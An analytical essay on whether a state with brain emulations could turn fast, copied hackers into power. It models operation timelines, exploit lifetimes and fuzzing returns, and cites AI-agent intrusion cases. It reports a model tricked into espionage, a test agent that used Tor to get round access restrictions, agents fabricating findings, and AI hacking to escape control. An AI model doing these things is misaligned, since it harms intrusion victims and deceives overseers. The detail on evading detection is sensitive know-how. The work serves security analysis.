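# Emulated hackers: cyber operations as the fastest use of a lead in brain emulation

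## Emulated minds, cyber operations and the argument that joins them

A whole brain emulation, also called an upload or an em, is a human mind run as software. To make one, researchers would scan a particular person's brain in great detail, and a computer would then carry out the same processes as the living brain. Nobody has yet made one of a human being. The idea has attracted economists, philosophers and computer scientists because whoever controlled such a mind could copy it and speed it up.

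Some of the writing on brain emulation concerns power between states. The first state to have emulations could use many fast copies of skilled hackers to attack its rivals' computers. Hacking needs little besides thought and computing, whereas engineers developing a new weapon also have to wait for it to be physically built and tested. Cyber operations might therefore be the quickest way to turn a lead in emulation into power. The evidence for this is indirect and comes from theory, the record of state hacking, and AI agents, which are the closest existing thing to a hacker that can be copied.

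### What counts as an emulation

*State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) follows a 2008 roadmap by Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom in distinguishing emulation from simulation. A simulation matches a brain's outputs, while an emulation does so by reproducing their internal causes at some chosen level of biological detail. The report's example is a language model trained on a person's diary. The model may write convincingly in the diarist's style, but if asked about a childhood memory that the diary leaves out, it will most likely invent an answer. An emulation would recall the memory or report that it had none.

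The difference matters for hacking because much of a good intruder's value lies in coping with systems they have never seen. It also matters when interpreting news about brain models. The Transmitter's *Stanford initiative aims to build digital twin of human* (2026) describes a plan to train an AI model on about 14,000 hours of brain imaging from roughly 100 people. Functional MRI, one of the project's main methods, cannot pick out single neurons, and Zanichelli and colleagues consider it too coarse for emulation.

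The largest complete brain map as of late 2026 is of a male fruit fly. Google Research announced it in September in *A connectomics milestone*, and it covers just over 166,000 neurons, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google maps entire brain and central nervous system*. Hobbyists soon had the map "playing" video games, and the neuroscientist Patrick Mineault replied that "we have not uploaded flies." His *Are flies playing Beat Saber?* (2026) explains that the map records how many connections join two neurons but leaves out the connections' exact strength and delays and the electrical properties of each cell. The Allen Institute's *How far are we from a human brain simulation* describes human brain emulation as "likely a few decades away", and Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that fewer than 500 people work directly on that goal.

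### Copying and speed-up

A human expert takes two or three decades to raise and train. Sotala (2012) points out in *Advantages of Artificial Intelligences, Uploads, and Digital Minds* that a digital mind can be copied as quickly as a file, at no cost beyond the hardware to run it. Each copy begins with everything the original knew. A state that wanted ten thousand first-rate hackers would need one who was willing to be scanned and enough computers to run the copies.

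Speed-up is how many times faster an emulation thinks than a biological human. Sotala estimates that a mind running 10% faster gains more than an extra month each year. *On the potential of superfast minds* (2024) reproduces much larger examples from Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014). At ten thousand times human speed, an emulation could read a book in a few seconds and write a doctoral thesis in an afternoon. At a million times, it could do a thousand years of intellectual work in one working day. These examples are illustrative, and nobody knows what speeds real hardware would allow.

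Copying an emulation and speeding it up are two ways to use the same computing power. *N* copies running at *s* times human speed for a calendar time *t* do *N* × *s* × *t* of human working time, and they need very roughly *N* × *s* times the hardware of one emulation at human speed. So a thousand copies at human speed do a thousand years of work in one year, as does a single copy at a thousand times human speed.

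Copying and speeding up emulated minds do not help equally with every task. Copies help only as far as the work can be divided. Sotala cites Amdahl's law, a formula for computers with many processors: if a fraction *f* of a job can run in parallel, *n* processors finish it 1 / ((1 − *f*) + *f*/*n*) times faster. The same formula applies to a team of people. If nine-tenths of a job can be divided, a thousand copies will finish it only about ten times faster than one, because a single mind has to do the remaining tenth. A speed-up shortens that tenth too, but it cannot shorten anything that happens outside the computer. Bostrom's fast mind would watch a dropped teacup fall for what felt like hours, and everything else in the physical world would seem just as slow. Sotala also notes that recent gains in computing have come mostly from doing more things at once, so extra machines may allow more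 copies well before they allow faster ones.

A state with many copies of emulated minds, fast copies, or both would have a cognitive lead, meaning it could do far more skilled thinking than a rival, or do it far faster.

### What hackers do

A cyber operation is entering computers without permission to spy, steal, alter or disable. A router, the box that connects a household to the internet, is enough to explain the vocabulary.

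The router has a settings page that asks for a password. Suppose the programmers forgot to limit the length of the user name, and an extremely long name makes the router skip the password check. This mistake is a vulnerability, a flaw in software or hardware that lets an attacker do what the owner forbids. While an attacker knows about it and the defenders (here the manufacturer and the household) do not, it is called a zero-day, because the defenders have had zero days to deal with it. To get into the router, the attacker must still work out exactly which characters to send and write an exploit, a program that sends them and gets in reliably. When the manufacturer finds out about the vulnerability, its engineers write a patch, a change to the software that removes it. The patch protects only the households that install it, and many people never update their routers.

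Once inside, the intruder may use the household mainly as a route to an employer worth spying on, through a laptop that somebody there uses for work. An emulated hacker is an emulation skilled at such intrusions, from finding the flaw to using the access.

### The argument as five premises

Set out in steps, the case for cyber operations as the fastest use of a lead in emulation runs as follows.

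1. **Hacking is mostly thought and computation.** An attacker reads code, guesses where the flaw is, writes an exploit and tries it on a private copy of the target's software. Little of this requires a laboratory or a factory.
2. **Emulations multiply thought.** A state with emulations can have more hackers, faster hackers or both, as far as its hardware allows.
3. **Rivals depend on flawed software.** Their armed forces, banks, power companies and research laboratories run programs with vulnerabilities that nobody has found, or that somebody has found and nobody has patched.
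4. **The attacker can turn access into power.** Inside a rival's computers there are secrets to steal, research to copy or spoil, and machinery to switch off.
5. **The rival cannot repair its systems in time.** The attacker finds and uses vulnerabilities faster than the rival can find them, patch them and install the patches.

If all five hold, the leading state gains on its rivals through hacking before its other projects have borne fruit.

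The argument needs all five premises. Someone who gave each an 80% chance and treated them as independent would put the chance that all five hold at about 33%. But they are not really independent. A very large speed-up strengthens premises 2 and 5 together, because it leaves the rival less elapsed time to react. A rival with good automatic tools for finding and fixing flaws, however, would weaken premise 5 even if the attackers were very fast.

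It also matters how much the conclusion claims, because that determines how strong premise 4 must be. On a modest reading, hacking is the first use of emulations to bring a benefit, even if the benefit is small, so premise 4 requires only that access be worth something. On a more ambitious reading, hacking could win what Bostrom calls a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to dominate all rivals. The gains would then have to be so large that the victim could not undo them by disconnecting machines, rebuilding or hitting back with ordinary weapons.

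That is a high standard. In the online discussion under Katja Grace's *Superintelligence 7* (2014), part of a reading group on Bostrom's book, one participant suggested that the American monopoly on atomic bombs after 1945 may have met it. Another replied that the Soviet Union had already recovered from losing much of its territory, army and industry to Germany in 1941 and 1942, and that the loss of a few cities would not have crippled it. We cannot settle that dispute from history, but if even a monopoly on atomic bombs is a doubtful case, it would take a good deal of argument to show that a monopoly on fast hackers would be decisive.

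### Who proposed what

The work of Anna Salamon, Carl Shulman and Bostrom is closest to this argument. Each supplies parts of it, and they have different actors in mind.

Salamon briefly mentioned hacking in *Whole Brain Emulation, as a platform for creating safe AGI*, a talk on joint work with Shulman. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, means an AI with the full range of human abilities. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies the risks of such systems, published the transcript.) She said one reason a world with emulations would not stay the same for long was that "single upload clans", groups of copies of one person, could take over "whether by economic means or by hacking". She did not explain how, and she described clans acting for themselves, without mentioning governments.

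Salamon does discuss governments elsewhere in the talk, in a passage about an arms race. Salamon said the United States was four years ahead of the next country with the nuclear bomb. If the leader in a race to emulation had a similar lead, and enough hardware to run its emulations at a hundred or a thousand times human speed, those four years would become four hundred or four thousand years of thinking time. Salamon presented this as hopeful, since the leader could use that time to design safety measures carefully.

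The case for emulated hackers combines the hacking from the first passage with the long lead from the second. The multiplication gives the same result whatever the emulations think about, so a state could spend its four thousand years on other countries' software. But a long lead suits hacking less well than safety research. Safety researchers can work through their centuries undisturbed, while hackers' targets install updates, replace machines and change passwords in ordinary time, and knowledge of a rival's network goes out of date when the network changes.

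Of these authors, Shulman (2010) writes most directly about nations, in *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms*. By a superorganism he means a group of related emulations whose members will sacrifice themselves for the group's aims. Every copy of a saved emulation starts with the same motives and loyalties. Its operators could test copies exhaustively, put them in staged situations and inspect the running software until they clearly understood those loyalties. Because experience might still change a copy's values, members of a superorganism would consent to be deleted after a limited time and replaced by fresh copies from the same saved state.

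Much of what Shulman describes would suit a hacking service, though he does not mention hacking. Agencies that depend on secrecy worry about leaks from their own staff, and tested copies with short working lives would reduce that worry. In his account, an emulation learns what a task requires, its operators save it in that state, and copies then carry out short pieces of the task while still fresh. One emulated hacker could spend what it experiences as months studying an operating system, and a thousand copies could then start from that knowledge, each working on a different part of the code.

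All this requires people whose copies would accept deletion. Shulman cites a survey of philosophers on a case in which a machine destroys a person's body and builds an exact copy elsewhere. More than a third accepted or leaned toward the view that the person survives, and slightly fewer thought that the person dies. A state would need only a handful of talented recruits who think the person survives, so it would not have to persuade the public.

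In Shulman's paper, a nation achieves dominance through economic growth. He considers economies that double in perhaps a matter of weeks, and argues that a nation that used self-sacrificing emulations while others banned them could quickly become the dominant economic and military power, possibly strong enough to disarm the rest. Growth that fast would be awkward for the claim that hacking comes first, because cyber operations might then precede other uses of emulations by only a few weeks or months.

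Bostrom's actor is an AI system. Grace's *Superintelligence 8* (2014) summarises the chapter in which he lists six "superpowers" that would help an AI take control of the world: intelligence amplification (making itself smarter), strategizing, social manipulation, hacking, technology research and economic productivity. The AI would use hacking to steal hardware, money and infrastructure, and to escape human control. A skill counts as a superpower only if it substantially exceeds the combined abilities of the rest of civilisation. A state with emulated hackers could succeed with less skill than that, because it would need to outdo only the defenders of the rivals it attacked, though allies and security firms that share their findings would narrow the difference.

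Grace also quotes an objection from the computer scientist Ernest Davis, who doubts that a large gain in intelligence must bring a correspondingly large gain in power. Bostrom had pointed to the small enlargement of the brain that set humans apart from other animals. Davis replied that the much larger enlargement before humans appeared had no such effect. Emulated hackers would be faster and more numerous than human ones but no cleverer, so an argument from brain size applies to them only indirectly. Davis's general doubt still applies to premise 4, because better hacking gives a state more access but may not give it a correspondingly large gain in power.

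Other writers have discussed related ideas. Sotala lists hacking and malware among the ways a digital mind could get hardware for more copies of itself. Robin Hanson and Shulman connected emulation with insecure computers in a 2008 exchange, as did Peter Eckersley and Sandberg later. Schneier's *The Coming AI Hackers* predicts that AI systems will find and exploit vulnerabilities at unprecedented speed and scale, in social and political systems as well as in software, but it does not discuss emulation.

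The argument is much easier to make for a state than for a small group. In the reading-group discussion, the AI researcher Paul Christiano considered a team with a billion-dollar budget and remarked that even a thousandfold rise in its productivity would leave it smaller than the world's militaries. A great power that produces a tenth of the world's output would overtake everyone else combined with a tenfold rise, and it already has an army and an intelligence service. A state is also a likely first owner of brain emulation technology. *State of Brain Emulation 2025 at a glance* (2025) sets the budget threshold for a wiring map of one human brain at $100 billion, which only governments and the very richest firms could afford.

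Christiano had a further doubt, which applies to states as well as small teams. He argued that taking things by force or theft works only for someone who is better at it than the rest of the world, and he would be "quite surprised" to find the world still completely unprepared once human-level AI looked plausible. Emulation might well give longer warning than AI, because someone would probably have to map and run a mouse brain first, then raise an enormous sum for the human one. Rivals who watched this happen would have years to find and patch their own vulnerabilities, and premise 5 would then depend on how they had used that time.

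## Which stages of a cyber operation speed up with faster minds

A rival's time to react depends on how quickly emulated hackers could work. Thinking a thousand times faster would shorten their operations by a smaller factor, because only part of an operation is thinking. During the rest, computers run long jobs, or the attacker waits for someone at the target to log in or open a message.

### Where the time in an operation goes

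An intruder begins by learning what software the target runs, which of its machines face the internet, and who works there. Faster minds can piece this together sooner, but scanning a large network still takes machine time, and some facts, such as how soon the staff install updates, can only be learned by waiting.

Next the attacker looks for a flaw. With a private copy of the target's software, they can search without access to the target's systems, so this stage takes only thinking and machine time. (The next section covers how quickly more hackers find more flaws.) Many attackers skip the search because they can use an old flaw that the target never patched. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) said of the AI-assisted attacks it saw in autumn 2026 that "none of the weaknesses being exploited are new or novel", as Martin (2026) reports in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’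 in AI-driven attacks*.

Hackers also write and test exploits in private, running each version and revising it when it fails. ExploitBench, a test made at Carnegie Mellon University, isolates this stage. It gives an AI model one of 41 known vulnerabilities in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs code from web pages, to turn into a working exploit. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) used the test in July 2026. Their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that the strongest models could run arbitrary code in 20 of the 41 cases on average, without a laboratory or any contact with a victim.

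Getting into a system may take almost no thought. In the summer of 2026, models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta reached real systems during security tests. *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) reports that they mostly used basic means such as trying exposed passwords. But if the plan relies on a person, the attacker has to wait for that person. That July, during AISI tests on simulated networks, an AI agent submitted harmful code for review. The reviewer recognised the harm and rejected the code, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East. A faster agent would have written the code sooner but still had to wait for the review.

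The intruder spreads from the first machine towards the ones that matter, collecting passwords and permissions on the way. A faster mind can make sense of an unfamiliar network sooner, but every command still has to travel to the target and back, and sometimes the intruder can't go further until an administrator logs in.

In the final stage, the attacker takes data or causes some effect. Connection speed limits how fast the attacker can copy a large archive. An attacker planning sabotage may have to wait until it would do more harm, since a power cut is worse in January than in May. Faster minds would speed up reading the stolen data, which can take human analysts longer than the theft.

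The table uses invented figures to divide a 100-day operation among these stages. Real operations vary enormously. The last column gives the rounded length of each stage if the hackers think a thousand times faster and nothing else changes.

| Stage | Thinking (days) | Machine time (days) | Waiting on the target (days) | Total at human speed (days) | Total at 1,000 times human speed (days) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
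| Studying the target | 20 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 22 | 2.0 |
| Finding a flaw | 35 | 1.5 | 0 | 36.5 | 1.5 |
| Writing and testing the exploit | 20 | 1 | 0 | 21 | 1.0 |
| Getting in | 1 | 0 | 2 | 3 | 2.0 |
| Spreading | 10 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 12 | 2.0 |
| Taking data or causing an effect | 4 | 0.5 | 1 | 5.5 | 1.5 |
| Whole operation | 90 | 4 | 6 | 100 | 10.1 |

The three stages of preparation shrink from 79.5 days to less than five. Defenders have their best chance of noticing the operation while the attackers are trying to enter the target's network or are inside it, and that time shrinks much less, from 20.5 days to about five and a half.

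### The elapsed-time formula

Let *T* be the length of an operation at human speed, *p* the share of that time spent thinking, and *s* the speed-up. The new length is

*T*′ = *T* [(1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*].

This is Amdahl's law again, with thinking in place of the part of a job that can run in parallel. In the table *p* is 90%, so at *s* = 1,000 the operation takes 100 × (0.1 + 0.0009), or about 10 days. Raising *p* by nine percentage points, to 99%, would cut that to 100 × (0.01 + 0.00099), or about 1.1 days, roughly a ninth as long.

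However fast the hackers think, the operation cannot take less than *T*(1 − *p*). With *p* at 90%, a hundredfold speed-up shortens a 100-day operation to 10.9 days, and going from a hundredfold to a thousandfold saves less than one more day. Cutting machine time and waiting from ten days to one would save nine. The attacker has some control over *p*, so a state with fast hackers would do well to pick operations that involve little waiting, such as attacks on machines it can reach directly over the internet, and to buy more ordinary computers for its tests.

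Faster minds help much less with a weapon that engineers must build and test-fire. If half of a ten-year project goes to building and testing prototypes, the project still takes five years with a thousandfold speed-up in thinking. Cyber operations against machinery can also require physical tests. The makers of Stuxnet, the program that damaged Iran's uranium centrifuges, reportedly tested it on real centrifuges first.

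Attackers also face delays on their own side. Lohn (2025), in *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance*, collects nine arguments that cyber conflict favours the defender, one of which is that attacks take time. Lohn also considers the idea that cyber tactics move at network speed, but whole operations and strategy move more slowly. Somebody has to decide which country to attack and what risks to run, and a minister who insists on approving each intrusion will think at human speed. The government could save time by giving its hackers standing permission or letting an emulation of a trusted official decide, but either would leave less control to the people who answer for the consequences.

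### Why computers would seem slow

If an emulated hacker running at 1,000 times human speed sends a command to a distant computer and the answer arrives 0.1 seconds later, the wait feels like 100 seconds. A test that takes ten minutes to run feels like a week. Salamon lists "subjectively slower computers" among the effects of emulation, because emulations would speed up whenever their computers did and so would never see computers improve. She counts this as an advantage for people trying to keep track of experimental AI programs, but for a hacker it is mostly a disadvantage.

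In ordinary time, though, the delay is small. If the hacker sends ten thousand commands one after another, with a delay of 0.1 seconds each, the operation takes about 17 minutes longer. The hacker experiences this as eleven and a half days of waiting. Better equipment could remove only some of the delay, because light in a glass fibre takes about a tenth of a second to travel halfway round the world.

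A waiting emulation wastes hardware, since it takes up roughly a thousand times as much as an emulation at human speed even when it is idle. Its operators could pause it until the answer arrives, run it more slowly, or give it a second target in the meantime.

Fast hackers would probably also work differently. A human programmer who is unsure whether a line of code works will usually just run it, because running it takes seconds and thinking it through might take half an hour. At a thousandfold speed-up, that half-hour of thought takes less than two seconds of real time, so an emulation might do better to reason out the answer. It could also write twenty versions of the code and test them at the same time on twenty computers. Human hackers run tests in parallel too, but they have less reason to, since they are usually the slowest part of the process.

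### More copies or more speed

A state with enough hardware for a thousand emulations at human speed can divide it in several ways. The next table compares them for the 100-day operation with *p* at 90%, assuming that teamwork brings no benefit and that each emulation starts a new operation as soon as it finishes the last.

| Copies | Speed-up | First operation finished | Operations finished in 100 days |
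|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 | day 100 | 1,000 |
| 100 | 10 | day 19 | 500 |
| 10 | 100 | day 11 | 90 |
| 1 | 1,000 | day 11 | 9 |

Extra speed is worthwhile up to a point. A hundred copies at ten times human speed have their first results on day 19 and still finish half as many operations as the thousand slow copies. Beyond that, more speed brings the first result forward very little and sharply reduces the total, because the fast minds occupy their hardware while they wait.

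If the operators instead save each emulation whenever it has to wait and run another in its place, the same hardware can finish about a thousand operations in the hundred days, each lasting only ten days. Running the minds faster then barely reduces the number of operations completed, provided that computers can run a single mind a thousand times faster. If computers keep improving mainly by doing more things at once, the state may have to settle for running more copies rather than faster ones.

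Copies let a hacking service take on more work even when they don't make it faster. Sotala cites the computer scientist John Gustafson's observation that the parallel part of a problem tends to grow as people add data, while the serial part stays the same. Extra processors can therefore handle a larger problem in the same time, even when they can't finish a small one sooner. With more copies, the service might target every ministry in a country instead of one, or examine a whole operating system instead of its most promising tenth.

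Speed matters more when each step depends on the one before, and most when the intruder is racing somebody. In the July incident, the agent used the anonymity network Tor to get round restrictions on the code-sharing site GitHub, which set off AISI's monitoring. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East reports that AISI stopped the tests and isolated the affected systems within about an hour of detecting unusual data transfers. That is quick by ordinary standards, but a mind running at 1,000 times human speed would have had almost six weeks to notice the defenders' first moves, think about them and prepare another way in. A thousand copies at human speed would do as many hours of work in total, but each would have only an hour to understand what was happening.

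### Ending the shortage of operators

Real cyber forces are short of people who can do this work. Max Smeets's *No Shortcuts* (2022), a book about why states struggle to build military cyber forces, ranks people as more important than exploits, tools, infrastructure and organisation. Experience takes years to build. AISI grades its test problems by difficulty and reserves "expert" for those that call for ten or more years in the field (*How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*). A government can offer higher pay, but it can't have more ten-year veterans next year than it has nine-year veterans today unless it hires them from somebody else.

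Emulation would remove that limit for any skill that at least one willing person has. It would also let a state copy a whole team. Suppose a dozen people, including programmers, analysts, a linguist and a power station expert, have worked together for years. They know whose hunches to trust and who should check whose work, which new recruits would take a long time to learn. A hundred copies of the team would know this from the first day. Fatigue would also matter less, since operators could replace tired copies with fresh ones.

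Copying does not supply everything else on Smeets's list. Lohn says the leading states have large teams and "significant infrastructure", including networks of machines that disguise where an attack comes from. Somebody has to rent, build or steal those machines, and a hundred teams need more of them than one. Copies also start with the same gaps in knowledge as their originals. If the original team has never understood a certain kind of industrial controller, its copies will have to learn about it too, although they could learn faster than people can. And because all hundred teams start with the same habits, a defender who learns to recognise the work of one may be able to recognise the others.

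### How scale and speed give intruders away

Every additional intrusion gives defenders another chance to notice. If they discover each one with probability *q*, and the discoveries are independent, the probability that they discover at least one of *n* intrusions is 1 − (1 − *q*)^*n*. If *q* is 1%, this probability is 26% for 30 intrusions and 95% for 300.

When one intrusion is discovered, how much the attacker loses depends on what the intrusions have in common. If they all rely on the same exploit, the manufacturer will patch the flaw, and security firms will tell their customers what to look for. An attacker with a great deal of thinking time could write different tools for every target, which few human teams have the resources to do. Finding a separate flaw for every target would be much harder.

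Speed can also make an attack easier to notice. In December 2026, the FBI published a warning about attacks that use AI agents, *Cyber Actors Use Super Intelligence to Automate Attacks Against US Government* (2026). (The FBI calls AI "super intelligence" because of an executive order, as *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks targeting U.S. government* (Skinner, 2026) explains.) The signs it lists include unusually fast decisions, rapid changes to failed requests, bursts of network traffic, and new accounts that appear within seconds. An emulated hacker working at full speed would leave similar traces.

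Attackers could avoid detection by slowing down and behaving like ordinary employees, but they would lose part of the speed-up. If the hackers in the first table had to spread through the network at a human pace, that stage would take its original 12 days, and the whole operation would take about 20 days instead of 10. How far attackers have to slow down depends on how closely the target watches its network, so emulated attackers could work at nearly full speed against a target that monitors its network poorly.

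### What AI agents did in 2025 and 2026

Some measurements already exist for AI agents, which are language models that carry out tasks with software tools. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes a Chinese state-sponsored group that used Claude Code, the company's programming agent, against about 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful intrusions.

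People chose the targets and told the model, falsely, that it was testing defences for a legitimate security firm. The model then did 80 to 90% of the tactical work. It mapped networks, found weaknesses, wrote exploits, tried stolen passwords and sorted stolen data by its value to an intelligence service. At the busiest times it made several requests a second. The group relied mostly on ordinary open-source tools and wrote code mainly to connect them to the model.

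Anthropic gives times for two parts of the campaign. In the first, the model took one to four hours to find a vulnerability, write an exploit, use it and explore what lay behind it. The human operator spent two to ten minutes reviewing the findings and approving the attack. In the second, the model took two to six hours to extract and analyse a database, and the operator spent five to twenty minutes reviewing the results and approving what to steal.

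On these figures, the elapsed-time formula gives a speed-up of only roughly 20 to 30 times if the model's hours shrink to nothing and the operator's minutes stay the same. This estimate is generous because some of the model's hours were machine time, and a finished report may sit unread while the operator sleeps. A thousandfold speed-up would therefore be largely wasted on an operation that stops for a biological human's approval, even if the human needs only ten minutes.

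The group also kept people involved because Claude often overstated its findings and sometimes made them up. For example, it reported passwords that did not work and presented public information as an important discovery, so the operators had to check its results. Emulated hackers should have this problem less, since competent humans test a password before reporting that it works. They would also find it easier to hand over their work, because an emulated hacker could pass on everything it knew about a network by being copied. Claude kept detailed notes so that other operators could continue an operation where it had stopped, and the group seems to have passed some of its access to other teams.

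The campaign's sustained activity eventually led Anthropic to detect it in the use of Anthropic's own model. But a state running emulations on its own computers would have no outside company monitoring them.

By late 2026 attacks of this kind were no longer rare. The FBI says that since at least October, attackers have used AI agents against organisations around the world, from reconnaissance to data theft. The American cybersecurity agency CISA has responded to "numerous" such attacks on federal, state and local government and on critical infrastructure, Skinner reports. Many involved ARTEX, an open-source program for testing a network's defences. According to ThreatRoundup's *FBI: AI Attack Kits Are Hitting Governments* (2026), attackers were misusing it within weeks of its release in July. GitHub stopped hosting it on 8 October, but a search of the internet up to late November found 8,427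 ARTEX control panels, of which 7,596 had first appeared after that date. Some belong to researchers and legitimate testers, but the spread of ARTEX still gives some idea of how quickly a software hacker can multiply.

ThreatRoundup also notes that people still pick the targets and supervise the attacks. Martin reports that the NCSC judged the agents' tools to offer nothing that a typical attacker did not already have. The attacks had, however, grown in speed, scale and persistence, and their cost had fallen. One would expect the same gains from emulated hackers.

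Criminals do not publish their failure rates, so these have to come from tests. AISI's best-known simulated network, "The Last Ones", has about 20 machines in four sections. An attacker who already has a foothold must complete 32 steps to take over the whole network, which AISI estimates would take a human expert 20 hours. In April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to finish. It succeeded in three of ten attempts and completed 22 steps on average, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*. A newer version succeeded in six of ten. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that this version was also the first model to finish "Cooling Tower", a simulated network with industrial equipment, succeeding in three of ten attempts. By July the best result on "The Last Ones" was seven in ten, and UK AISI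 and CAISI found that a Chinese model, Kimi K3, could finish it in one of ten attempts. No human helped in any of these attempts.

For "The Last Ones", AISI measures a model's effort in tokens, the fragments of text that it reads and writes, rather than in hours, so the results bear more on autonomy than on speed. But they also offer a hint about *p*. The models kept getting further as AISI allowed them more tokens, up to the limit of 100 million, and AISI expects that they would have gone further with more. This suggests that attackers on a network like this one are limited mainly by how much thinking they can do.

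The tests also suggest how copies could make up for unreliability. A model that succeeds once in ten attempts has a 96% chance of at least one success in thirty. Attempts are also cheap. According to AISI, a full-length run cost about $85 with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and an estimated $1.19 with the Chinese model DeepSeek V4-Pro, although neither usually got near the end. But "The Last Ones" has no defenders, and models aren't penalized for setting off alarms. On a real network, failed attempts might alert the staff before one succeeded.

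The designers of the networks in those tests also deliberately left a route open. AISI's hardest test network, "Zero Energy", has no planted flaw, and two models have now solved it, according to KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026). fromIT's *An AI model hacked a hardened test network* adds that a model broke into the hardened network on every run. The NCSC's response, *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (1 December 2026), advises organisations to expose fewer systems to the internet and install patches within hours.

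## How finding software flaws scales with more hackers

Finding a flaw took more thought than any other stage of the hypothetical 100-day operation, and a state could assign as many emulated hackers to it as its hardware can run. It is less clear how many more flaws they would find, because other people have already searched most important programs, searchers tend to find the easy flaws first, and copies of one person are likely to look in the same places.

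### What a thousand times the effort might buy

Suppose a team finds ten flaws a year in an operating system, and the state then multiplies the effort by a thousand. The table uses invented figures to show the result under four simple rules.

| How discoveries grow | Flaws found in a year with 1,000 times the effort |
|---|---|
| In proportion to effort | 10,000 |
| With the square root of effort | about 316 |
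| One more flaw for each doubling of effort | about 20 |
| Quickly, until a stock of 50 flaws runs out | 50 |

Under the square-root and doubling rules, each new flaw takes more effort to find than the last. If the stock of flaws runs out, the state has found them all and must wait for programmers to introduce more in new code.

Even 20 flaws might be enough. One reliable flaw in an operating system that a whole government uses could give access to thousands of machines, and the other 19 would be spares for when the manufacturer patches it. The total matters more if the state wants a separate flaw for every target, so that the discovery of one intrusion doesn't expose the rest.

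### How long exploits take to write, and how long they last

Hackers rarely publish records of their zero-days. *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights* (Ablon and Bogart, 2017), a study for the RAND Corporation, draws on 207 exploits that one private group gathered between 2002 and 2016. Ablon and Bogart believe the collection resembles what a sophisticated state might hold.

The group took a median of 22 days to get from finding a flaw to having a working exploit, based on the 159 exploits for which this time could be calculated. Nearly a third took a week or less, about one in ten took more than 90 days, and the slowest took 955 days.

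An emulated hacker running at 1,000 times human speed would experience 22 days in about 32 minutes, and 955 days in about 23 hours. But these are calendar days, which include nights, weekends and sometimes months when an unfinished exploit was set aside, so the thinking may have taken much less time. If computers spent even one of the 22 days running tests, however, an emulation would still need slightly over a day. Some exploits also work in the laboratory but fail on real targets, as one of the slowest in the collection did, so their developers have to wait for results from outside the laboratory.

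The 32 minutes also exclude the time spent finding the flaw. The group's records do not show how long that took, but people in the trade told Ablon and Bogart that finding a flaw usually takes longer than writing the exploit.

Ablon and Bogart estimated that the group's exploits lasted 6.9 years on average. They counted an exploit as dead when somebody outside the group made the flaw public, with or without a patch. A quarter of the exploits died within about 18 months, and a quarter lasted more than nine and a half years. Neither the type of flaw nor the kind of software made a statistically significant difference to how long an exploit lasted, though the sample was small.

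Ablon and Bogart also measured overlap, the share of vulnerabilities found by one party that another also finds. Outsiders found and published 5.76% of the group's stock in a typical year and about 40% over the 14 years. They cite earlier estimates ranging from 0.08% for well-tested software to about 10% a year.

If exploits are lost at a constant rate, as Ablon and Bogart assumed in estimating the average life of 6.9 years, about 13.5% should be lost each year, more than double the figure of 5.76%. The lower figure is a median across years, for a stock that also included exploits of uncertain status and some that had stopped working after programmers rewrote the code for other reasons. A state planning its own stock might reasonably expect to lose between 6 and 14% of it a year to public discovery.

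The leader in brain emulation would not know how many flaws its rivals had secretly found. Ablon and Bogart could compare the flaws one group had found only with published ones, so their study does not measure how much the flaws found by two intelligence services overlap. Their data also end in 2016, long before AI agents began searching for flaws.

They offer two explanations for the low overlap. Flaws may be so plentiful that two searchers rarely find the same one, or so hard to find that few people find any particular one. A state with a thousand times the effort would find enormous numbers of flaws in the first case, but might find only a few more in the second.

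### Why random testing gets expensive

The best measurements of the rising effort needed to find flaws come from fuzzing, which tests software by feeding it huge numbers of random or slightly damaged inputs and watching for crashes. Böhme and Falk (2020) report in *Fuzzing* that Google had used it on more than 25,000 machines and found about 16,000 bugs in its Chrome browser. Their own data came from tests on almost 300 open-source programs, which took more than four years of computing time.

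Böhme and Falk found that twice as many machines find the same flaws in half the time. In one set of 25 programs with known flaws, 512 machines would need less than a minute to find what one machine found in five hours and forty minutes. But to find one additional flaw in the same time, a tester might need twice as many machines, and twice as many again for the next one. The researchers calculated the times for larger fleets by dividing the recorded times by the number of machines, rather than running the fleets. This assumes that the machines lose no time coordinating, so a real fleet would do somewhat worse.

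In the paper's hypothetical example of attack and defence, Google's 25,000 machines have stopped finding flaws. Google runs the same tests on 100 times as many machines for a month, finds five critical flaws and fixes them. An attacker with the same tools would then need 100 times as many machines as Google did, or 250 million, to find at most five more in a month.

Böhme and Falk explain the pattern with a model in which each test is like drawing a ball from an urn and putting it back. Let *p*<sub>i</sub> be the chance that a random input sets off flaw *i*. After *n* inputs, the expected number of different flaws found is

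*S*(*n*) = Σ [1 − (1 − *p*<sub>i</sub>)^*n*],

with the sum running over all the flaws in the program. This one formula can produce proportional growth, rising cost and exhaustion. While *n* is small, each term is close to *n* × *p*<sub>i</sub>, so twice the effort finds twice as many flaws. As *n* grows, the tester keeps setting off the common flaws again and has to wait longer for each rare one. When *n* is so large that even the rarest has turned up, *S*(*n*) stops at the total number of flaws.

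Suppose a program has one flaw that a random input triggers once in a thousand tries, another once in ten thousand, and so on, each ten times rarer than the last. A million inputs will find 3.7 of these flaws on average, and a billion will find 6.7, so a thousand times the effort finds three more. If there were more rare flaws for every common one, the extra effort would find more.

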